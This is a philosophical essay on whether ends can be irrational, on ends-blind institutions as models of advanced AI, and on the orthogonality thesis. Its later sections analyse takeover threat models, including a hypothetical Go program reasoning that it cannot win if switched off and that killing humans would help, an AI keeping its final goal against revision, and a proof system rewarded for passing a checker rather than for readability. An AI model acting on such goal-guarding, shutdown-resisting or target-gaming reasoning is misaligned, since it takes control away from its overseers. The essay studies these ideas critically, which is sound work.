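Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is probably the best single case for thinking that an end can be irrational. If a surgeon offers him a mildly painful operation on Wednesday or an agonizing one on Tuesday, he chooses the agonizing one. He knows that he will be the one in pain and that it will hurt as much as it would on any other day. He makes no mistake about how to get what he wants, so if something is wrong with his choice, it must be what he wants.

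The man is imaginary, but in an interview with the journal *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) compares his attitude to the common habit of postponing an ordeal despite knowing that delay will make it worse. Someone might put off an hour of dental treatment today and have three hours next month. Parfit says that the extra pain is a reason not to postpone, and that distance in time is no reason to do so. The treatment will hurt just as much when it comes, and it will still happen to the same person.

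Philosophers who side with Hume can try to find a fault in the man that doesn't lie in his ends. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses two versions of the story by the philosopher Sharon Street. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday bitterly regretting the appointment he made. Street points out that his earlier selves are then effectively at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make it suffer. A Humean could say that his fault is inconsistency over time. In the other version, he does not mind the pain even while it is happening. But then it is unclear that he is in agony at all, and his choice looks odd but harmless.

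The first version supports Parfit. On Monday the man gets exactly what he wants, and on Tuesday he has to live with it, but he never chooses a bad means to an end he has at the time. To say that on Monday he ought to consider what he will want on Tuesday is to criticise what he cares about on Monday, and calling the fault "inconsistency" obscures the fact that this is a judgement about ends.

A Humean can still insist that the man is merely strange. People who met him would suspect a brain injury or a confused belief about the calendar, and that suspicion may make his preference seem more irrational than it is. Parfit stipulates that the man has neither, but people don't always set such suspicions aside when they judge the case.

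If Parfit is right, a person can be irrational in what he wants for himself when he draws an arbitrary line between two equal pains. But this example does not show that a prosperous tyrant who wants to stay in power is irrational. Horkheimer wanted reason to be able to condemn tyranny, and for that he would need a much stronger argument about what people owe to others.

### Hume, Simon and Nozick

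In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that reason cannot judge ends. On his account, reason discovers truth and falsehood, and a belief is true or false because it agrees or disagrees with how things are. Passions and actions do not agree or disagree with anything in that way, so they cannot be "contrary or conformable to reason". He therefore concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

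This argument proves more than many people who cite Hume want it to. Staying in bed is not true or false either, so by Hume's reasoning, the traveller who wants to be in Lisbon, knows about the train and stays in bed anyway has done nothing contrary to reason. Finlay accepts this conclusion, and notes that other philosophers call it absurd or even unthinkable.

So Hume can't support someone who thinks practical reason consists of one rule, "take the means". That rule binds people whatever they desire, so she can't reject all rules about ends on the ground that reason never binds people regardless of their desires. She can still reasonably say that nobody has produced a convincing rule about ends.

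Hume's premise that only true or false things can go against reason is also open to doubt. Fear is not simply a belief, but people call it unreasonable to be terrified of a spider one knows to be harmless. Something seems to have gone wrong even though the person's beliefs are all correct. A Humean will say that "unreasonable" here is a loose way of saying that the fear gets in the way of what the person wants. That reply works for most phobias, but less well for the Tuesday man, whose indifference frustrates no wider aim until Tuesday arrives.

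The economist Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize for his work on decision-making, agreed that reason cannot supply ends. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "a gun for hire" that can serve good goals or bad ones. Spender (2024) opens *Simon and Knight* with a passage that gives the grounds for this view. Reasoning can begin only after someone supplies premises, and choosing an action requires both facts about the world and values to achieve. Reasoning about what to do therefore always starts from some value that it has not proved.

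But reasoning about facts also starts from unproved premises, and few people conclude from this that reason can't tell a true belief from a false one. They compare their starting beliefs with one another and with what they observe, and give up the ones that don't fit. People seem to treat ends in a similar way. A woman who has wanted to be a surgeon since she was eight may discover during her first month on a ward that she really wanted to be admired. Simon's defenders can answer that observation independently checks beliefs and that nothing comparable checks values. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because reasoning about facts and reasoning about ends both depend on premises.

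Robert Nozick argued in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that instrumental rationality, which he called the default theory, is part of every theory of rationality and may be the only part they all share. This is a good reason to doubt the strongest normative claim, because a theory that did not count skill with means as rational at all would be very unusual.

Nozick's point is compatible with the mildest claim, however. Every legal code forbids theft, but nobody concludes that a code's other laws aren't law. Nozick didn't think instrumental rationality was enough, and he proposed further conditions that rational preferences should meet. A person can accept his point entirely and still think that the clerks have only the part of rationality that nobody disputes.

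### A discovery or a redefinition?

An assayer who tells a prospector that his nugget is not gold has found out something about the nugget. It is harder to say what a critic has found out when she says that the clerks' skill is not genuine reason, because a defender of the clerks may know as well as she does how they choose routes and that they never ask what is in the crates.

In "Persuasive Definitions" (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson described a use of words that fits this situation. A speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps the praise or blame attached to it, and so changes what people admire or condemn. Suppose people call a man uncultured because he is badly read and speaks clumsily. His friend replies that culture in the true sense is imaginative sensitivity, which the man has in abundance. The friend wants others to transfer their respect for education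 to sensitivity. Stevenson noticed that words like "true" and "real" often introduce such definitions. He did not think they were always dishonest, since the friend may be right that sensitivity deserves more respect than it gets.

"Genuine reason" looks like a case of this. The critic takes a term of praise, defines it so that skill at choosing means no longer counts, and hopes that people will admire that skill less.

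But a follower of Horkheimer can say that the other side redefined the word first. According to *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, Aristotle and his followers thought full rationality included choosing ends wisely, and the narrow meaning arose in the age of Hobbes and Hume. Someone who now calls a ruthless negotiator "perfectly rational" may also be using Stevenson's device, because the word keeps its old praise while the negotiator meets only part of the old standard.

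An older meaning isn't automatically the correct one, though. "Silly" once meant blessed, but using it to mean foolish today isn't a mistake. Stevenson's idea explains why people on both sides fight over the word "reason", but it doesn't settle whether ends can be mistaken.

David Chalmers's test for verbal disputes is more useful here. Both parties give up the contested word, and if they can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute, the dispute is not merely verbal. Chalmers allows an exception for very basic concepts, which people may be unable to express in other terms, and suggests that the moral "ought" might be one of them.

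The mildest normative claim passes this test. Parfit can say, without using the word "reason", that some ends are mistaken no matter what the person who has them cares about, and that people can find this out by thinking. Hume would deny it. The claims about self-defeat also pass. Korsgaard's becomes the claim that nobody is bound to take the means to an end unless something gives the end authority. Horkheimer's becomes a prediction about what happens to people who never assess their ends.

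The strongest claim, unlike the critic's other claims, seems to depend on the word "reason". Suppose a critic and a Humean discuss the clerks without using that word or any synonym. They agree that the clerks compare routes, draw valid conclusions and correct their mistakes. They may disagree about whether anyone can know that shipping land mines is wrong, but that disagreement is about the mildest claim. If they agree about that too, and one of them still says that the clerks are "not really reasoning", they seem to have nothing left to investigate. Nor can the critic say that "reason" is too basic to replace, because she has just stated her other claims without it.

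### What do people ordinarily mean?

If the strongest claim is largely about a word, how people use such words matters. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman (2013) proposed that some concepts, called dual character concepts, have two separate standards for membership. Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual-character concepts*, describe the original experiments and then challenge the conclusion.

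In one of them, participants read about George, whose job is to run experimental studies and analyse the data, but who has no interest in finding the correct answers. They rated their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. On average, people slightly agreed with both statements for "scientist" and other words of this type. For most words, they did not agree with both. They said that a woman who fills prescriptions but doesn't care about helping anyone is a pharmacist, and mostly rejected the claim that she is not truly one. When a striped zoo animal turned out to have donkey DNA, they said that it wasn't a zebra.

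This suggests that the clerks may reason in one sense, because they do what reasoners do, but not in another, because they lack what reasoning is for.

Phillips and Plunkett think the "two standards" pattern has little to do with a special kind of concept. They gave 100 people new stories about words that were supposed to have only one standard, and asked them to rate their agreement with statements from 0 to 100. One story was about a table of contents with wrong titles and wrong page numbers. Across the new stories, average agreement was about 55 that the thing belonged to its category in a sense and about 62 that it did not truly belong. Both averages were reliably above the midpoint, so the pattern appeared even with words that should not produce it under the theory.

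A second study, also with 100 people, made the pattern disappear for words that were supposed to have it. Participants read, for example, about a soldier with a poor sense of direction who quarrels with his comrades. They rated the people and things in such stories as non-ideal, but strongly agreed that each belonged to its category and rejected the statement that it did not truly belong.

In a third study, Phillips and Plunkett kept the original stories but changed the conversation around them. In one story, Greg paints fashionable pictures only for money. In one version of the conversation, artists in a café are gossiping about whether he counts as an artist. In another, tax lawyers have to decide which of them should handle his case. Phillips and Plunkett report that such context can change whether people give the two-sided answer, and they conclude that ordinary flexibility in language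 probably explains the results.

Others accept that the words have two uses but explain them differently. Keiser, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, argues that such words have several related meanings, much as "book" can mean a physical object or the text printed in it. *Dual Character Concepts in Social Cognition* (2017) proposes that a "true" scientist is someone committed to the ideal function of the role. On any of these accounts, an ordinary speaker can say "in a sense, yes, but not truly" about the clerks without having discovered anything about them. The studies make it more plausible that critics and defenders often mean different things by the word, but they don't show that either side uses it correctly.

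Igor Grossmann, Richard Eibach and colleagues (2020) tested the vocabulary more closely in "Folk Standards of Sound Judgment", comparing "rational" with "reasonable". They asked people to describe rational and reasonable persons, and studied how the two words appear in news reports, soap operas, legal opinions and digitised books. They also ran experiments in North America and Pakistan, where their participants included bankers and street merchants. Several experiments used economic games such as the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another. People tended to associate a rational player with keeping the money and a reasonable one with sharing it. Overall, they understood rationality as the abstract pursuit of one's preferences, and reasonableness as balancing those preferences against circumstances and moral concerns.

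If this is right, ordinary English already has a word for each side of the dispute. A critic can say that the blind freight office is rational but not reasonable, without claiming that it lacks reason. Horkheimer might not be persuaded, because he thought that people's idea of reason had shrunk. He would have expected a survey to find that people take "rational" to mean pursuing one's own preferences. Such a finding is evidence of what the word means now, but it can't show whether people lost something when it came to mean that.

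The word "intelligent" raises a similar question. For "People's Conceptions of Intelligence" (1981), Robert Sternberg and colleagues asked people in a library, a supermarket and a railway station to list behaviour typical of an intelligent person. When other people rated such behaviour, the results fell into three groups: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence, which included having a social conscience. But a typical feature need not be a necessary one, just as a penguin is a bird even though it can't fly. To find out whether people think intelligence requires judgement of ends, a researcher could ask them whether a brilliant and remorseless poisoner is intelligent.

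Knobe (2026) warns that a survey that forces people to choose one answer can hide that they feel drawn to both, so such a study should let people rate "he is intelligent" and "he is not truly intelligent" separately. Even then, "not truly" would be hard to interpret. Knobe notes in another paper, *In a Deeper Sense*, that people might also use the phrase about someone who gained a status by illegitimate means. Someone who says that the poisoner is not truly intelligent may simply be condemning him.

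### Would such a reasoner be weak?

Suppose the critics are right that reason includes the ability to judge ends. George at his laboratory bench would still produce data as accurate as his colleagues', as long as he followed the procedures carefully. The Tuesday man would still get the appointment he wanted. The clever manager, who knows that shipping land mines is wrong, would still get them to the buyer on time. Each of them falls short of some standard, but that standard doesn't measure how well they do what they set out to do.

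A critic needs a further premise to show that a reasoner who cannot judge ends must be weak, namely that skill with means depends on judgement of ends. To show that no such reasoner could exist, she needs the premise that skill with means is impossible without that judgement. Neither premise follows from any definition of reason or from Korsgaard's argument, which is about whether people ought to take the means to their ends, not whether they can find those means.

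The best evidence that reasoning about means depends on judging ends comes from cases like the clerk who unknowingly sends a crate of fresh fish through a hot port. But the clerk lacks knowledge of the customer's purpose, and he could have that without any opinion about whether the purpose is good. A confidence trickster may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do, without needing to ask whether they are worth having.

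## Do ends-blind institutions show that advanced AI could be dangerous?

Ends-blind institutions show that competence does not guarantee good ends, which removes one reason for expecting a very capable machine to be safe. They don't show that anyone can build a machine more capable than people, or that its goals would be bad. They also leave open whether a mind with no ability to judge ends could be skilled, because the people who supply an institution's skill have that ability, even when they don't use it at work.

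Written out in full, the argument from institutions to machines looks like this:

1. Some organizations pursue a goal very competently although nobody in them has examined whether it is worth pursuing.
2. Some of those goals are harmful.
3. So competence in pursuing a goal does not ensure that the goal is a good one.
4. Nothing about machines rules out the same separation in them.
5. So a machine could be very competent and pursue a harmful goal.

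People who make the argument usually leave out the second and fourth steps. The second is necessary because an unexamined goal can still be good, as when the ends-blind freight office delivers insulin. The fourth is the most doubtful, since an organization and a machine may become competent in different ways.

The argument requires only that ends-blind rationality exists and can be effective. One clear case is enough to show both, such as the English hospital that met its waiting-time target while its eye patients lost their sight. Ends-blind rationality need not be dominant, because the hospital would show that competence does not guarantee good ends even if every other institution regularly reviewed its purposes.

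The argument doesn't depend on the ends being unexamined. The men who ran the Nazi security headquarters had thought about their goals for years, and their example supports the third step at least as well as that of the railway clerks. The critique of instrumental reason adds an account of how an organization can do great harm when hardly anyone in it wants to.

Dominance supports a different worry, that ends-blind institutions will build advanced AI and decide what it is for. Writers on AI often express both worries in the same paragraph.

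### Weizenbaum and the scientists who proposed land mines

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the critique into computing. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Users confided in it, and some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recounts that this reaction made him an early sceptic of AI.

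In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum attacked what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason". He wanted to keep certain tasks away from computers, though he did not deny that machines could be intelligent. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he granted that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself and was willing to consider it a kind of animal.

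Weizenbaum's argument relied on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes. Deciding is computation, so people can program it, while choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotion and other things nobody can put into numbers. A computer could decide which of two cargoes would earn more, but only a person could choose whether to carry land mines. He concluded that, since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

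This combines the mildest normative claim with an acknowledgment that skill with means is real. But Weizenbaum drew a rule for people from it. He worried more about what people might hand over to machines, such as law cases, psychotherapy and battle planning, than about what machines might do by themselves.

One of his examples uncomfortably resembles the freight office. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think moral objections were enough, so they proposed the widespread use of land mines as an alternative.

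These scientists had judged the bombing and wanted it to stop, so they were not blind to ends. But they apparently thought a moral objection would have no effect unless it came with a technical proposal, and the proposal they made was dreadful. The story is therefore better evidence of the prestige of calculation than of anyone's inability to judge ends.

Weizenbaum also worried about programs that nobody understands. *What computers shouldn't do*, another slide in the series, from the University of St Andrews, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works without knowing the reason for a particular move. *The Limits of Computation* notes that Weizenbaum foresaw in 1972 how hard it would be to contest a computer's decision. This can matter even when a program isn't especially capable. A clerk can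 ask the owner of the freight office why he refused her a day off, but if a program drew up the rota, the owner may not know why.

### Companies as slow AIs

Weizenbaum thought people were handing too much over to machines. Later writers argued that companies are already machines of a sort. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) called corporations artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. He thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small by comparison.

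The idea became much better known in December 2017, when two science fiction writers put it forward within a fortnight. One of them, Charles Stross, described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a congress of hackers in Leipzig. Corporations are legal persons with goals, they outlive their members, and they can replace any employee, including the chief executive. Whatever a company makes, it also has to bring in revenue or go under, so Stross compared it to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can reach into paperclips.

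Stross's main example is the car industry, together with oil, road building and insurance. Car accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year worldwide, a side effect of the drive to sell cars. But Stross credits governments with making cars much safer by requiring seat belts and crumple zones. He argues that regulation restrains companies imperfectly, because industries recruit or corrupt their regulators and rules arrive late. He expects it to work even worse on AI software that changes faster than any legislature can act.

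So Stross uses companies as a guide to what machines may do. He does not believe in the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will soon transform the world, and in 2017 he saw little evidence that anyone would soon build a humanlike mind. His argument doesn't depend on such a mind, because a program doesn't have to resemble a person to learn to hold people's attention by showing them whatever alarms them.

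The political theorist David Runciman extended the comparison to governments in *The Handover* (2023). He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man, and argues that people have lived with artificial agents for centuries. States can fight wars and run up debts that no individual citizen would have chosen. In his view, much now depends on how these older agents combine with AI.

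### Why Chiang draws the opposite conclusion

The other science fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* in December 2017. He begins with an example from the businessman Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang used to find such stories odd because the AI was supposed to solve problems that no human could, but it never stepped back to ask whether its plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. He calls this ability *insight*. Then he realized that the world was already full of machines without insight, namely corporations. The people who run corporations presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

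Chiang has supplied most of the argument from institutions so far. He wondered how anything could be so capable and so lacking in insight, and he found real examples. He concludes that fears of superintelligent AI, though probably sincere, don't reflect a real threat, even though his examples could make Musk's AI seem less absurd. He thinks the fears show that technologists cannot imagine moderation as a virtue, and have created "a devil in their own image".

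Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, found this argument baffling in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies and superintelligent machines would both pursue narrow goals, but he argues that this likeness is no evidence that such machines will never exist, just as fusion power plants aren't impossible because they resemble stars. He adds that the fear of these machines did not start in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed it before the billionaires took it up.

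He is right about the logic. Even if Musk fears AI because he is ruthless himself, the fear could still be correct. Most of Chiang's essay is about capitalism, but he does give two reasons for doubting the threat that don't depend on psychology. One is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could equally well imagine it as a kindly genie or a recluse who proves theorems. That is a reason to be unsure whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, rather than to be confident either way. The other is that the best AI of the time, which had taught itself Go, was no use for cooking scrambled eggs. That was a judgement about the systems of 2017, and it is now dated.

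Chiang also makes a version of the normative claim when he says that insight would be the best test of whether an AI has human-level cognition. He may be right, but his own examples show that a machine could fail this test and still be dangerous. By his account, a corporation has no insight and can still ruin its competitors.

He could answer that a company's cleverness comes from people who do have insight, so companies can't show what something without any insight could do. This is a good reply, and the main difficulty with the fourth step of the argument. An institution shows that people can *use* their skill without their judgement of ends, but not that the skill could *exist* without the judgement. If the two belong to a single capacity, as a follower of Horkheimer would say, engineers might be unable to build one without the other. Settling that takes evidence about machines rather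 than more examples of companies.

### Are companies good models of advanced AI?

People have compared companies with AI to reassure as well as to alarm. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths, but points out that they have also been "a great force for good in the world". If artificial agents can do no worse than corporations, perhaps nobody should worry about having more of them.

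The Arbital page *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rejects both uses. Arbital is an explanatory site, and Yudkowsky wrote most of its pages on AI. The page argues that companies are poor models of superintelligence and lists the differences. Each difference affects both how well companies support the argument and how much there would be to fear if the argument's conclusion were true.

One difference is that companies consist of people who may refuse. Tobacco companies did terrible things, but their staff would presumably have balked at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. Suppose a harmful plan needs the help of twelve employees, and each independently has a one in ten chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

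1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

If the company replaces them with twelve copies of one program that always respond alike, the chance is only 0.10. The figure of 0.72 is too optimistic about people, who tend to follow one another, as Browning's policemen did. Objections can also fail, and the officials who objected to Robodebt did not stop it. But institutions do contain people who may object, and a machine might have no such check. This difference makes companies weaker evidence about AI, because they never lack judgement of ends altogether, but it also makes the machine more worrying.

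Companies are also subject to laws that can punish the people inside them. An executive who breaks the law for her firm may go to prison, while the shareholders keep the profit. In Arbital's example, a company has a rival's chief executive assassinated. Even if the company gained, the people who took the greatest risks would not receive all of the benefit. A machine would have no career or liberty to lose, so this deterrent would not work on it directly. It could still work on the people who build and run the machine, which may be enough as long as they can still stop it.

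The largest difference between institutions and advanced AI is ability. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses three categories from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A system might be superhuman because it thinks faster than people, combines many minds, or thinks better thoughts. Companies come close to being superhuman only in the second way. They can design every part of a smartphone because they can divide the work into pieces that individual people can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

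A calculation shows why adding people helps less and less. Suppose the freight office asks its staff for ways to save money. The savings from their ideas follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 100 euros a day and a standard deviation of 20. The manager always picks the best idea.

| Proposals | Average saving from the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 euros |
| 10 | 131 euros |
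| 100 | 150 euros |
| 1,000 | 165 euros |

Going from a hundred proposals to a thousand takes nine hundred more people and adds 15 euros. The office also adopts only ideas that at least one of its people could think of, and the manager has to be clever enough to recognise the best one.

Because of these limits, other companies, governments and the public can usually understand what a company is doing and respond. The fairly tolerable record of companies is therefore weak evidence that a machine without such limits would be tolerable too, so the reassuring version of the comparison fails. This difference doesn't support the alarming version either. No company is an example of an agent that outthinks everyone else, so anyone who predicts such a machine needs other support for the prediction.

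Companies also differ from the paperclip maximizer in their motives. Arbital notes that they sometimes act as if they want to survive, and sometimes as if their executives are lazy. Stross agrees that a company has several aims at once, including those of whoever is in charge. But Arbital is comparing real companies with an imaginary machine that has only one aim by definition. Actual AI systems might have mixed motives too. If so, they would be more like companies than the list suggests, and perhaps easier to live with.

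The differences mostly make companies weaker evidence about advanced AI, but they also give more reason for concern about any machine that did combine great skill with a harmful goal. They do not affect the first three steps of the argument, which are only about organizations.

### Who will direct the machines?

Now suppose the owner of the freight office buys a program that plans routes better than any clerk, so the land mines arrive a day earlier. The program does exactly what he asks and never deceives him, and he can switch it off whenever he likes.

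Nothing has gone wrong with this machine. It has no goal that its owner would reject, and research into keeping AI systems under their owners' control would not help the people who step on the mines. Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes a 2023 essay in which Chiang worries about AI in the service of companies. None of Alexander's objections to Chiang's earlier worry refutes this one. Weizenbaum had a related concern. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, he wrote that science and technology "are sustained by their translations into power and control".

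If ends-blind rationality dominated modern institutions, ends-blind institutions would almost certainly build and direct the most capable machines. Nobody has shown that it does, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on so broad a claim, because only a few organizations build the most advanced systems. An investigator could ask how those organizations choose their goals, and who can overrule them, without judging modern institutions as a whole.

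Arbital calls it "derailing" to answer concerns about superintelligence by saying that corporations are the real danger. That is fair when the reply is meant to end the discussion, but it would be unfair to anyone who thinks both dangers are real. The two are connected in at least one way, since a company racing its competitors has less time to check what its system has learned to pursue. A machine could have a harmful goal whether or not instrumental reason dominates institutions, but that dominance may affect how likely a harmful goal is.

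### Morozov and the intelligence of office work

In a 2024 essay for Boston Review, the writer Evgeny Morozov argues that ends-blind institutions have already shaped what people mean by artificial intelligence. Early AI tools, he says, mirrored the instrumental reason of clerks and administrators in the companies, agencies and armed forces that paid for the research. His best example is Herbert Simon, who tried to build a science of public administration in the 1940s. In 1957 Simon helped create the General Problem Solver, a program that compared means with ends and did best when someone had clearly defined the goal. Thirty years later, the computer scientist Terry Winograd remarked that the techniques of AI are to the mind "what bureaucracy is to human social interaction".

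Morozov's history relies on the descriptive claim, particularly on dominance, because he thinks these institutions were powerful enough to crowd out other kinds of research. He reports an objection from within the field that, if AI did serve the military, the military gave researchers a great deal of freedom. He responds by asking why that freedom produced so few radical ideas. The question is reasonable, but researchers can be conventional without anyone pressuring them.

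Morozov also makes a normative claim, which differs from Horkheimer's. He objects that AI researchers reduced intelligence to pursuing goals, and his objection applies even when someone has examined the goals. He wants room for curiosity and play, and he borrows from the engineer and novelist Hans Otto Storm the example of someone who picks up an interesting stone and only then finds a use for it. He also mentions Heidegger's idea that people notice the world differently when they grow tired of hammering. In the same way, a bored clerk might be the first person in the freight office to wonder what is in the crates.

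This is an attractive picture of how people come to reconsider their goals, but it is an incomplete reason for thinking that today's AI is dangerous or harmless. If intelligence includes more than solving problems, a system that only solves problems lacks part of intelligence but may still solve them extremely well. Morozov is mainly asking what else people might have built, so this is more a limit on how others can use his essay than a fault in it.

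### A proof that nobody has read

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) applies the critique to OpenAI's announcement, on 8 September 2026, of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About ten thousand software agents produced the proof in eighty-eight hours. It ran to 166 pages, with 616,000 lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As far as was publicly known when Gamburd wrote, no human had read it in full.

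Gamburd takes one of his epigraphs from Horkheimer and Adorno, who wrote that thought becomes an automatic process, "aping the machine it has itself produced". He points out that "enlightenment" can mean the eighteenth-century programme of replacing authority with public reason, or the moment when a person sees why something is true. People used to assume that the programme depended on such moments. He says that a proof nobody has understood is not enlightenment in either sense.

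Gamburd does not object to machines as such. Two mathematicians worked on the same problem with machine assistance, and one of them explained their main ideas to a colleague in a half-hour telephone call. He expects trouble when machines produce proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. He thinks this will happen, because training rewards machines for producing proofs that pass the checker, not for making them readable.

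Understanding is missing here, rather than judgement of ends. Mathematicians had wanted this problem solved for generations, so nobody can say the goal was unexamined. Gamburd's case looks more like the hospital and its waiting times. The checker's verdict used to go together with knowing why a theorem holds, which people valued, but a system rewarded for the verdict alone may supply it without that understanding. He therefore relies on existence and effectiveness, and on a mild normative claim about what proofs are for. His essay gives little direct reason to fear a catastrophe, since an unread proof hurts no one. But it does suggest, without any comparison to companies, that a machine can become very good at meeting a target while leaving out what made the target worth having.

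### Did the Enlightenment cause the split, or did people abandon it?

In a 2026 online forum exchange, two writers disagreed about where technical skill without moral reflection comes from. One defended Horkheimer and Adorno's view that the Enlightenment's own drive to master nature can narrow reason to a concern with efficiency. The other replied that the Nazis rejected Enlightenment values from the start, rather than narrowing them, and kept the technical skill. He added that barbarism is far older than modernity, and that liberal democracies have done better than earlier societies by almost every measure of human welfare.

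The two agreed on more than they disputed. Both accepted that a society can keep its technical skill and lose its moral reflection, which is the existence part of the descriptive claim. They differed over the cause, and partly over the meaning of "Enlightenment reason". The Nazis abandoned it if it includes criticism and universal rights, but kept it if it means mastery through calculation.

Settling what "reason" means leaves open whether modern organizations make it easier for people to pursue means without considering ends. Barbarism is older than these organizations, but they may still have made it more common. A useful study would compare organizations that divide work finely with those that don't, and ask in which of them people more often lose sight of what their work does.

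The argument about AI depends little on whether the defender of the Enlightenment or the follower of Horkheimer is right. The defender's account may even support it more. If a regime can discard its moral principles and still run its trains on time, then skill at running trains does not depend on those principles. The two accounts differ more over what to do. The defender would have people protect the courts, rights and free criticism that restrain those in power, including whoever owns the machines. The follower of Horkheimer would also have them change how organizations divide up work, so that more of the people who keep a system running can see what it is for.

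## Does a definition of intelligence that includes wisdom remove the danger?

A definition of intelligence that includes wisdom does not remove the danger of a capable machine with a bad goal. People who adopted the definition would have to stop calling the machine intelligent, but it could still do everything it could do before. The danger would shrink only if machines could not become very capable without also becoming good judges of ends, and whether that is true does not depend on how anyone defines intelligence.

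The word "intelligence" still deserves some suspicion. According to two philosophers, the people who warn that AI could end humanity also shift between different meanings of the word.

### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the warning as a short argument:

1. AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
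2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So such an AI puts the survival of humanity at risk.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general intelligence*, the kind humans have and more of it, while in the second it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

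Müller and Cannon then try giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout, starting with general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, can but are not inclined to, reflect but never revise a goal, or revise it but do not act on the change. Müller and Cannon think all four options conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

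That fact doesn't prove their point. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so one brilliant mind that never gave up a terrible goal would support it, no matter how many others gave theirs up.

Müller and Cannon next suppose that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs already play chess and Go better than any person, but a chess program deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of other things that affect whether it wins, such as electricity, computing power and its opponent's weaknesses. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine could widen its view as the general does, they ask why it would not go on to question its own goal.

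Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. On the usual account, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could not conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They find this line between what it can and can't work out arbitrary.

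The line is less arbitrary than it looks. The thoughts the program may have are nearly all about how to win, while those they say it would lack are nearly all about whether winning matters or what else does. The general who abandons a battle is still thinking about how to win, because she wants to win the war. Whether engineers could build a mind that stays within that limit is a fair question about minds, and the ambiguity of the word "intelligence" doesn't answer it.

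Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that they may have missed a sound argument for the larger risk.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He goes through the same four options. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can. It would also act on any goal it had revised, because a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its goals is an open question and may depend on its design.

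His case therefore depends on the remaining option, that a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal and keep it. Suppose the freight office's route-planning program has the single goal of maximizing deliveries, and something prompts it to consider refusing weapons instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of deliveries. It will make 1,000 deliveries a day if it keeps its goal and 900 if it changes it, so it keeps its goal.

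Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximizer adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximizer would then rewrite its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

He answers the Go example by separating two meanings of "accessible". A superintelligent program could consider any thought that people can consider, but it would not accept every one, since intelligence includes rejecting falsehoods such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad is false when killing everyone makes no difference to the number of wins, and the program rejects the claim because it is intelligent.

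But when people say that killing everyone is bad, they don't mean that it would make a program lose some games. Häggström addresses this problem but gives less attention to a second one. His argument needs a machine with one clear, fixed final goal, and he admits that people may have no such goal. He attributes human indecision to confusion about what we want. A machine that learned its aims from examples might be confused in the same way, and it would then have no single standard for defending its present goal.

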